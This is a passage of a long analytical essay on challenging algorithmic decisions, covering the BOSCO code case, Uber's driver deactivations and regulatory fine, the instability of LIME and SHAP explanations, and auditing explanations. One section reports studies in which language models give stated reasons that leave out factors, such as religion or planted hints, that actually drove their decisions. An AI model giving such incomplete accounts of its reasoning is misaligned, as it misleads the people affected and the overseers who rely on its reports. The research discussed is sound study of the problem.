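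BOSCO is easier to challenge on substance because it can be compared with a legal text. If the code refuses a widow whom the regulation entitles to the discount, the code is wrong, and nobody has to debate what energy poverty means. If the regulation sets the income limit too low, correct code will apply that limit, and Civio would have to take the matter to lawmakers or challenge the regulation. A bank's model usually has no such text. An applicant can compare it with discrimination law or the bank's lending policy, but neither specifies how many points to deduct for a missed payment.

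### Access for experts only

US courts can handle confidential evidence with a protective order, which makes a party disclose the material but limits who may see it and how they may use it. Under a strict order, only the other side's lawyers and independent experts may see it. The Tribunal Supremo suggested similar safeguards for BOSCO as examples, including a ban on sharing the code or using it for other purposes, a signed undertaking and a duty of confidentiality. Its order to the state does not impose any.

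The argument for this middle way is that it lets someone check the result without giving the owner's secrets to people who could use them to harm the owner. SAS had reason to fear a competitor with its source code, but much less reason to fear a statistician who would face penalties for passing it on. Restricted access also protects third parties. Checking one Houston teacher's score required the test results of many children. A court could hardly give those results to every teacher who asked, but an expert could analyse them on a secure computer. The EU's rule that a court or authority weighs trade secrets case by case could allow this arrangement.

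The Houston expert saw more of the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. His failure helped the teachers, because the judge treated it as evidence that nobody outside SAS could check the scores. In another case, a company might cite an expert's access as proof that its system had been open to inspection. An order should therefore cover everything in the table above and let the expert run the system with changed inputs. If the owner is unwilling to release the software, the expert could use it on the owner's premises, but the owner would then have to show that it was the version that produced the disputed result. A cryptographic proof might confirm this without revealing the model.

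Paying for an expert is another problem. A teacher facing dismissal might have a union to pay for one, but someone who has lost a discount on her electricity bill probably does not. If each expert has to keep the findings secret, the next person with the same complaint must pay for the same work again. A court could reduce this problem by protecting the code and the personal data while allowing experts to publish any errors they find. A ban on republishing the code would be a minor inconvenience for Civio, whose lawsuit would serve no purpose if it could not report what it found.

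For a program like BOSCO, full publication seems better than expert-only access, unless the state can identify a specific security risk. The state has no competitors, the rules are already public, and more readers are likely to find more mistakes. Expert-only access makes more sense for a commercial model. If the vendor refuses even expert access, the Houston ruling suggests that a public body should stop using the score for decisions that require due process.

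## Uber's driver deactivations before courts and a regulator

When drivers disputed Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud, Uber accepted that software had flagged them but said that its employees had made the decisions. The drivers therefore needed to know what those employees had done. They could not have learned this from a description of the software, and repeating a calculation would not have settled the dispute.

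Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, with support from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange and a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had sent each driver a message saying that it had deactivated the account because of fraud and that the decision was final. Only the third driver's message said what the driver had supposedly done. The other three had no specific allegation to answer, whereas a driver accused of taking a needless detour on a particular trip could reply that the road was closed.

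The drivers argued that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions and had not let them give their side. They also wanted Uber to explain the logic of the decisions and their consequences. In two related cases, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola asked how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

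Uber replied that its ERAF software only flagged possible fraud, using dozens of detection rules. It said two members of its operational risk team then made the decision, and that internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond what the software had reported. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people were meaningfully involved. In a statement quoted in VICE's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*, Uber welcomed the ruling and said a specialist team reviewed deactivations manually.

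### Why the Court of Appeal doubted the human review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber lost because it had not explained how its risk team influenced these decisions, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The court did not find that Uber had invented the team. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the team worked in Kraków and Uber had not shown that its work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures showing how often the team spoke to drivers after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

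The protocols were weak evidence for Uber because they show what reviewers should do, and a company can have an excellent protocol even if the two employees reviewing a case confirm every alarm. Uber's privacy notice also listed deactivating users involved in fraud as an example of automated decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with its account in court.

The third driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible, so neither the ban nor the right to an explanation of an automated decision applied.

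This outcome is defensible for the third driver, who knew the accusation and had been able to answer it. But the rule behind it could deprive other drivers of an explanation they need. A company could hold a short interview, base its decision on the software's alarm anyway, and then argue that it owes no explanation because a person was involved. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a note on the judgments, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to cases where the decision was fully automated, since an algorithm can be crucial even when a person takes the final step. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

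### Half an explanation

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight each had "at an aggregate level". Uber had objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court said these concerns could not justify withholding everything, because Uber could disclose part of the information.

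The objection about fraud checks is stronger than the similar one about gaming credit scores, because a driver who knows exactly how long a detour must be to trigger an alarm can keep each detour just below that length. Aggregate weights avoid this problem by leaving out the exact limits, but they are of limited use to an innocent driver. Knowing which trip the software flagged would help her more than knowing that detours count for more than cancelled trips. Naming the trip would also reveal little about the rules, and Uber had already told the third driver what behaviour it objected to.

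Six months later, two of the drivers, from the United Kingdom and Portugal, were back in court because Uber had not complied. According to the union ADCU's press release, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent them more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the logic of the software. Uber had also argued again that the decisions were not automated. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court rejected that argument and held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

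Uber failed in April because it could not show what the reviewers had contributed, and again in October because it described the reviewers but left out the software. A driver needs to know what both the software and the reviewers did to find out where a mistake happened. The software may have misclassified a detour around a road closure as fraud, or it may have raised a reasonable alarm that a reviewer confirmed without looking at the map.

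### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, the AP said that Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers. Uber's system temporarily deactivated a driver's account when Uber suspected fraud or the driver's customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

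The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, adds that the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped the violations. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. This finding rests on Article 13 of the GDPR, which governs what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. Uber should therefore have told drivers about automatic deactivations before any happened to them, whereas the drivers in the Amsterdam suits relied on their right to ask afterwards.

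The investigation began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the AP, because Uber has its headquarters in the Netherlands, and worked with the AP throughout. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations it penalised.

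Uber rejects the decision and the size of the fine. A spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

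The AP and the Court of Appeal examined mostly different decisions, so the fine is not a second assessment of the risk team in Kraków.

| Deactivation | Who examined it | What they found about human review | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, for alleged fraud | Court of Appeal, for four drivers | Not shown to be meaningful for three drivers, plausible for the one Uber had interviewed | Two employees made each decision |
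| Temporary, for suspected fraud | AP | None | Suspensions were usually brief |
| Temporary, for low ratings | AP | None | Its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions |
| Permanent, for persistently low ratings | AP | None | It never automated permanent deactivations |

Only the last row contains a direct contradiction about what happened. Uber's statements about temporary suspensions are compatible with the AP's finding, because an employee who reviews a suspension after the driver complains took no part in the decision to suspend her. A driver suspended for three days loses three days' income even if the review then clears her.

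The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone suspended over suspected fraud, so it is too narrow a basis for calling the fine extreme. The AP has not said how many drivers were affected in total. It calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine is about 1.85% of the 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, below the maximum of 4%. An appeal court could accept that the decisions were unlawful and still reduce the fine.

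### What a regulator can see

A driver knows when her app stopped working and what message she received, but not when the software raised its alarm or whether an employee reviewed her file in between. Records of when the alarm and the suspension occurred could settle whether anyone did. If thousands of suspensions each followed an alarm within a second, nobody can have reviewed them first. A single fast suspension would be much weaker evidence, because the company could call it a technical fault.

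A regulator that obtains such records and the company's internal instructions can compare the two. The CNIL mentions joint checks and an analysis of the evidence but does not list the records that the authorities examined, so it is unclear whether they proved the absence of human review this way or relied on Uber's own description of its process. In either case, the AP could make a finding about how Uber treated whole groups of drivers, whereas the Court of Appeal could rule only on the four drivers before it and reached different results for them.

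The 171 drivers also alerted the authorities to problems that none of them could have corrected alone. The same complaint led to an earlier fine of €10 million in December 2023, when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) objected that the form for requesting personal data took too many steps to reach in the drivers' app, and that the wording of those steps did not lead drivers to it. An authority can establish that such a design makes the form hard for everyone to find, even though individual drivers may blame themselves.

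Regulatory action has serious drawbacks for the individual driver. The fine came six years after the CNIL received the complaint in 2020. A fine also does not reopen a driver's account or compensate the driver, whereas the penalties in the Amsterdam suit were payable to the two drivers. Nor can drivers count on a regulator to act. According to European figures for 2018 to 2023 cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases.

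Collective lawsuits may combine some of the advantages, because a court hearing a claim for many drivers has more reason to ask for records about all of them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, told Reuters that it is preparing one to seek compensation. In another, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV and Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaks the ban on automated decisions when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

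A regulator can also act on a missing explanation without first proving that the decisions were wrong. In 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000 for not adequately answering several customers who asked why its system had refused their credit card applications despite their good credit. Such a failure is fairly easy to prove because the request and the reply are usually enough evidence.

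### What an explanation must say about the reviewer

If a human reviewer decides whether to deactivate a driver, a feature attribution for the fraud score explains only why the software raised an alarm. The reviewer may have relied on something else, such as an earlier complaint from a passenger, and an explanation that leaves out the reviewer then omits the actual grounds for the decision. If the reviewer merely confirms alarms, an explanation that doesn't say so hides the fact that the software decided.

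The driver needs to know the reviewer's role and whether that person had the power to clear her, but not the reviewer's name. European data protection authorities have long required a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to PPC Land, the AP's draft guidance of March 2025 said that reviewers must also overrule the system when the case calls for it.

The explanation should also state what the reviewer looked at and when. Suppose the software flags a driver for a detour around a closed road. Even a conscientious reviewer will probably confirm the flag if she sees only the planned route, the actual route and the higher fare. With a record of road closures or a reply from the driver, she could recognise the mistake. If the explanation lists the evidence she saw and the time of her review, the driver can point out what was missing and tell whether the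 review came before the suspension or only after the driver complained.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the system is harder to interpret. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers in a year and the reviewers clear 10 of them. Either the software is nearly always right or the reviewers miss most of its mistakes. To find out, an auditor could take a random 100 of the 990 confirmed cases and have independent investigators check them against the full trip records. If they find one mistake, the low rate of overruling is probably justified. If they find 20, the reviewers have probably missed about 200 innocent drivers and cleared only 10.

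The rate still belongs in the explanation, because it helps a driver or a regulator decide whether to look further. If Uber had been able to tell the Court of Appeal that its team cleared a third of the drivers it reviewed, the court would have found it difficult to call the review "purely symbolic". Uber can easily calculate the figure once for everyone, and disclosing it wouldn't show anyone how to avoid an alarm. Uber's arguments about trade secrets and fraud therefore give it little reason to withhold information about its reviewers, even where they justify keeping some of the software's rules confidential.

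The law may soon put less emphasis on whether a person took part in the original decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let a company decide by software alone even where a person could have made the decision. PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have been different under that text. If lawmakers adopt it, more drivers may have to rely on a review after the decision, and they would need the same information about that reviewer.

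## The Tübingen experiments and the many explanations of one decision

Bordt and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, obtained their conflicting accounts of the same decision with ordinary models, public datasets and popular explanation software. They used the settings proposed in the software's documentation wherever there were any. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes how providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately. That is misconduct someone might uncover, but a provider that uses every method as intended can still end up with an explanation that suits it without having done anything wrong.

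An explanation can include only factors recorded in the data. If smoking causes a disease but the data record age and not smoking, an explanation may attribute a diagnosis to age. Even among the recorded factors, there is generally no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, and the way LIME and SHAP work shows why.

### How LIME and SHAP divide up a decision

LIME replaces the model with a simple formula that holds only near one person. The software makes up many applicants who resemble her, runs the model on each of them, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

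score ≈ a + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt + …

Made-up applicants count more in the fit the more closely they resemble her. The explanation consists of the weights b₁ and b₂, without the constant a. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that a change that moves all nearby scores up or down can therefore alter the constant and leave the explanation the same.

The weights depend on how wide a neighbourhood the software uses, and each set of weights is the best fit for its own neighbourhood. Suppose a model adds one point for every €1,000 of income up to €32,000 and nothing after that, and subtracts 0.8 points for every €1,000 of debt. The applicant earns €30,000. If the made-up incomes lie between €28,000 and €32,000, income gets a weight of 1 and counts for more than debt. If they are €10,000, €20,000, €30,000, €40,000 and €50,000, all counting equally, income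 gets a weight of 0.56 and counts for less than debt.

SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference person's score. It switches the inputs one at a time from the reference person's values to hers and records how the score changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

share of an input = average over all orders of (score after switching it − score just before)

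The shares add up to the whole difference. When there are many reference people, SHAP also averages over them. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for games with several players.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which this averaging changes the reasons. A short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. SHAP splits the 4 units equally between credit history and card use. The table compares SHAP's values with how much the risk would fall if the applicant corrected only one factor.

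| Factor | Share under SHAP | Fall in risk if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

People can know exactly how a model works and still disagree about the main reasons for its decision. A lender that gives two reasons will name late payments and enquiries if it uses SHAP, but credit history and card use if it tests the effect of correcting one factor at a time. If the entry for card use is wrong, the SHAP letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. But testing single corrections fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and so neither counts as a reason.

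### The explanation method

Bordt and colleagues compared explanation methods on a dataset from the 1994 US census with 12 facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They trained a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000. It was right for 87% of people in the test data. They explained its predictions with two versions of SHAP, with LIME, and with DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals. For one person, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first. In newer census data from California, the SHAP and LIME explanations matched for some inputs and differed for others.

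Even a single method can produce many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each borrower in the German Credit dataset, which records 20 facts about each one.

They published charts for the first few people in each test set rather than picking extreme cases, but the charts cannot show how often methods disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, which covered six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

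A lender can reply that the methods measure different things, so their results need not match. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but point out that it lets the lender choose what to measure. They compare the problem to clustering data, where two groupings can both be sensible and neither is "more correct". Experts can reject a method that ignores the model altogether, but they can't reject SHAP, LIME or DiCE on that ground.

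Testing which explanation is more faithful to the model may not settle the matter for an outsider. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight such tests and proved that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose either of two bad factors triggers the penalty, and an applicant has both, but the explanation names only one. If a tester keeps that factor and removes everything else, the penalty remains, so the explanation looks sufficient. If the tester removes only that factor, the other one still triggers the penalty, so the named factor looks irrelevant.

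### Parameters and chance

LIME's user chooses the width of the neighbourhood and the number of made-up applicants. Counterfactual methods need a measure of similarity. SHAP's user has to decide whether the values that replace an applicant's own should fit the rest of her file. The two versions of SHAP generally agree only if the inputs are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, and income and debt rarely are.

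Chance also affects the result. An exact SHAP calculation needs the model's score for every combination of switched and unswitched inputs. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million combinations per reference person, so most software uses random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this sampling. They ran SHAP five times on the same model and applicant, each time with a different sample of 100 reference people, a sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials.

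The least stable leading reasons they report came from a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. Two runs for the same person gave different leading reasons 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the usual leading reason stayed first in about 96 to 97% of runs. Even on Give Me Some Credit, each input's share changed little between runs, but a tiny change can reorder inputs whose shares are almost equal. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

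LIME appears to be even less stable. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did.

Bordt and colleagues cite research that recommends good values for some of the parameters, though they did not run a separate experiment on them. A lender can cite the manual to defend a default setting, or this research to defend a different one. An applicant who receives the result of one run also cannot know what the result of another would have been.

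### The shape of the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary separates the cases it approves from those it refuses. Two models can have different boundaries and be equally accurate, because they differ mainly on combinations of inputs that few real people have. Explanation methods often run the model on these combinations.

Bordt and colleagues trained two models on ten facts about diabetes patients to predict whether their disease would progress more than the median over the next year. Linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, was right for 71% of patients in the test data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right for 74%. The models made the same prediction for 94% of patients and different predictions for the other 6%, a difference researchers call predictive multiplicity. Even when the predictions matched, SHAP could produce different explanations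 for the two models.

Counterfactuals were just as sensitive to the choice of model. For a typical person in the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that reversed the gradient-boosted tree's decision also reversed the decision of logistic regression, a simpler model. In a breast cancer dataset, many counterfactuals for linear regression changed only one measurement, while none for the random forest did, although both models had similarly low error rates.

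Bordt and colleagues also trained two linear regressions on the breast cancer data, one with the real diagnoses and the other with random ones. The first was right for 96% of cases and the second for 36%, but their SHAP charts were hard to tell apart. A plausible-looking explanation is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything.

The type of model seems to matter most. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and traces their conflicting SHAP explanations to differences in model type. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) found far less disagreement among models of the same type. It compared gradient-boosted trees from three software libraries on simulated credit data, using the same reference people. Models from the other two libraries gave the same leading reason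 as the first library's model for 94 to 97% of refused applicants. The inputs had been grouped into six broad factors, which probably increased the agreement.

A lender has to choose some model, and no rule determines which of two equally accurate models it should choose. To call the choice dishonest, an outsider would need evidence, such as an internal email, that the lender chose the model for the explanations it would produce.

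### The reference data

Changing the reference set can change a SHAP explanation even when the model, the method and the settings stay the same. Bordt and colleagues created an artificial dataset with two groups, which readers can think of as men and women, and explained one woman's result twice, first using only women as the reference set and then using the whole dataset. Almost all of the responsibility moved from one input to another. In the standard calculation, comparing a woman only with other women also hides the effect of her sex, just as comparing the applicant in the earlier loan example with a borrower who had missed a payment hid the effect of the applicant's own missed payment.

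Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect for simulated loan refusals. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version they chose these people at random, and in the other they chose those most similar to the applicant on the factors the model used. The leading reason for refusal differed between the two versions for 32% of applicants. The table shows one of the largest changes.

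| | Applicant | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts at least 90 days late | 1 | 0.10 on average | 0.40 on average |
| Contribution of card debt and limits | – | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of late payments | – | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Total difference in risk score | – | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Compared with the random group, the applicant stands out for late payments. The similar people had all paid late too, so card debt is the main reason in that comparison. Other factors make up the rest of each total. Both comparisons are sensible. The first shows how she differs from a typical successful applicant, and the second shows why someone with a similar record succeeded where she failed. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice between them as a policy question that SHAP cannot settle.

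### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can make a decision and write the reasons for it, so the provider does not need LIME or SHAP. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons omit factors that influenced the decision. They had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university places. Another language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers called a factor hidden if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions but appeared in the stated reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

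In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. Its reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women without citing sex as a reason, and two favoured formally written applications.

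These effects are small, and about a third of those found across all the tests have confidence intervals that include zero. Some pairs may also have differed in more than the intended factor. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. However, the researchers counted a factor as mentioned even if the model dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a factor still affects the decision, the stated reason is false, but the researchers do not count the factor as hidden.

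Other researchers insert a misleading hint into a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model that writes out its thinking before it answers. The final answer left out the hint in 67% of them. In 55.4% of the cases, the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. *Lie to Me* (2026) finds that model families differ widely in how often they mention the hints, and that models mention hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving breaking rules.

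*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about how a model works, since no text can list every influence. But it doesn't help a refused applicant, because an omission can mislead her even if everything in the letter is true. She should ask for the model's thinking as well as its answer, since the thinking often contains more.

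Some evidence also favours such explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a language model's behaviour better when they could read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can pass this test and still hide a factor, such as religion in the loan experiment. A factor that changes only a few decisions in a hundred hardly affects how predictable the model is, though it may have decided the complainant's case.

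*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the reasons a language model gives as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP results. The comparison can reveal a discrepancy, but SHAP's results also depend on the reference data. Some developers use a language model only to turn SHAP results into readable prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that this can produce a fluent but unfounded account that is more persuasive than the correct one.

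### Fixing the method in advance

Regulators could prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. A lender could then no longer choose between explanations after seeing what they reveal. An expert with access to the model could repeat the calculation to check whether the lender had followed the rule.

Shanklin and colleagues tested how far the purpose of American refusal letters can guide such a rule. They examined a procedure, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that groups related inputs into factors and uses SHAP to compare a refused applicant with an approved profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate it with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold instead, because the letter should show where the applicant fell short of it. They found no equally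 clear answer for factors that act together, such as the short credit history and heavy card use in their example.

A rule about the threshold would also leave the lender more freedom than it seems to. Sudjianto and Burakov's two comparison groups both consisted of people who had just passed, so either group could satisfy a rule requiring applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The regulator would have to specify how to select those applicants as well.

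Random variation between runs is easier to remove. With only six factors, an exact SHAP calculation takes 64 runs of the model per reference person, so Sudjianto and Burakov did not need to sample combinations. But stability alone is not enough reason to choose a method. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that replaces the reference people with a few summary profiles. Its results barely changed between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit its top three reasons often differed from those based on the full data.

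A prescribed method would have blind spots that every lender's explanations would share, and lenders could still choose their models. It still seems better for an opponent than letting lenders choose the method, as they do now, because the choice would be public and the party with something to hide would not make it. Sarpong and Commey propose a weaker measure, a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A lender that completed it truthfully would reveal which comparison it had chosen, but could still choose whichever one suited it.

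### Reporting several explanations together

Hwang and colleagues want providers to run SHAP several times and report how much the results vary. The extra computing time is a weak objection to doing this for a single complaint. Their run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs for one applicant would take less than a minute.

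If late payments rank first in every run, the applicant knows that the main reason she was given does not depend on the sampling. But every run could use the same convenient comparison group. To reveal that choice, the lender would have to report results for other groups, and someone would have to decide which ones. Reporting everything is impractical when a single borrower has more than 100 counterfactuals.

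How to combine the results depends on what the applicant wants. If she is planning a new application, she may do best to work on the factors that most of the explanations name. If she is looking for an error, she should check every factor that any of them names, because the false entry may appear in only one and an average would push it down the list. The lender should give her the separate results, even if it puts a summary first.

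### Requiring models that people can read

Bordt and colleagues concluded that to leave the user of a complicated model no discretion at all, lawmakers would have to ban the model and require one that is interpretable in itself, such as a short table of points. The formula of such a model shows how each input counts, so nobody needs LIME or SHAP to approximate it. The researchers expected most of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, but knew of no research that had tested them with opposing parties.

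The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, complicated models beat simple ones on credit data by enough that institutions are unwilling to give them up. In the Tübingen experiments the gap was small, at 76% against 74% on German Credit and 74% against 71% on the diabetes data. These are small datasets, and a bank with millions of records may gain more from a complicated model. It can measure that gain on its own borrowers, and should have to publish the figure if it gives this as its reason for refusing to use a simple model. SCHUFA's decision to make its new score a sum of points suggests that at least one large agency can tolerate the loss in predictive performance.

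An interpretable model still leaves the lender some choices. The lender may be able to choose among several simple models that are equally accurate but use different inputs or weights. Unless it has to disclose all the points, it can also choose which reasons to put in a letter, as in the American scorecard example. A readable formula can also be a bad one. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, on random diagnoses. Anyone could have read its weights, but seeing that they were worthless required a comparison with real diagnoses.

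## Cryptographic proof and what an auditor can verify

Regulators could choose the explanation method in advance, but an applicant who was refused a loan would still have to trust that the lender used it. She cannot see the model, so the reasons in her refusal letter might be unrelated to it.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her position to that of someone turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer refuses people because of their skin colour. That is illegal, so he gives another reason, such as a guest's white shoes. The reason fits her case because her shoes are white, but she cannot see whether he refuses everyone in white shoes.

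A company can automate this trick. It makes the decision with a model that uses a forbidden factor, such as age. It then builds a second model that ignores age but gives the same result for this one person, and explains that model instead. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a model always exists. Half of all possible models that use only permitted factors would work, because for any one person half of them output yes and half output no. A single explanation therefore cannot show that the company is honest, however sensible it looks.

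### Comparing explanations across people

Several people can learn more by comparing their experiences. In this invented example, the bouncer secretly refuses everyone over 40.

| Guest | Age | Shoes | Group | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | White | 2 people | Admitted | – |
| Ben | 52 | White | 2 people | Refused | White shoes |
| Carla | 58 | Black | 5 people | Refused | Group too large |
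| David | 29 | Black | 5 people | Admitted | – |
| Ewa | 61 | Brown | Alone | Refused | Came alone |

Ana got in with white shoes and David with a group of five, so the reasons the bouncer gave Ben and Carla must be false. Ana and Ben differ only in age, which suggests that the real rule is about age. No case in the table contradicts the reason Ewa was given, but the bouncer invented that one too. Checking for contradictions can expose a false explanation, but an explanation that passes the check may still be false.

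Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted factor but get different results. They prove that a model produces such pairs only if it uses a forbidden factor. In a real dispute, the company could reply that the two people differed in a permitted factor the comparison left out, or that it changed its model between the two decisions. Anyone comparing decisions therefore needs all the inputs and the date of each decision.

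How easily an explanation can be refuted also depends on its type. "We refuse everyone in white shoes" is a general rule, so one counterexample refutes it. A SHAP explanation doesn't state a rule, so if it attributes a refusal mostly to a missed payment, another applicant who missed a payment and got a loan does not contradict it. A counterfactual is easier to refute than a SHAP explanation, but only with someone who matches the applicant in everything except the stated change.

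Finding a contradiction can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four characteristics as forbidden (employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner). They took 50 people's profiles and gave each one the forbidden characteristics of the other 49 in turn. The result changed in 4.25% of cases when they swapped all four characteristics, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and personal status. They estimate that, to be 99% sure of catching such a model, a tester needs 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. A regulator can run that many tests, but a single applicant can't, and the company may block anyone who sends too many queries.

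Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether customers or a campaign group could check explanations by pooling them. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold for everyone sufficiently similar to the person who received it. If the rule covers 1 in 100 people, a pool of 1,000 decisions contains about ten that can test it. If it covers 1 in 100,000, the group needs a million decisions to find ten. In general, they prove that

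decisions needed ≈ constant ÷ share of people covered by the narrowest explanation

The share of people an explanation covers can be tiny. In an artificial dataset with *d* facts about each person, they show that for some people a simple linear explanation either gets at least a sixth of the similar cases wrong or covers no more than 1 in 3^(*d*−1) people. With 20 facts, that is about one person in 1.2 billion.

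Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people without access to the model can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy. That seems right, but Ben only needs to find Ana, not to obtain a guarantee. They also accept that some explanations can be checked when a model uses only a few facts in a table, as many credit models do. More worryingly, this implies that a provider can protect itself by giving narrower reasons. "White shoes, in a group of two, after 11 pm on a Friday" is much harder to refute than "white shoes", and it looks more informative.

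### Does an examiner need explanations at all?

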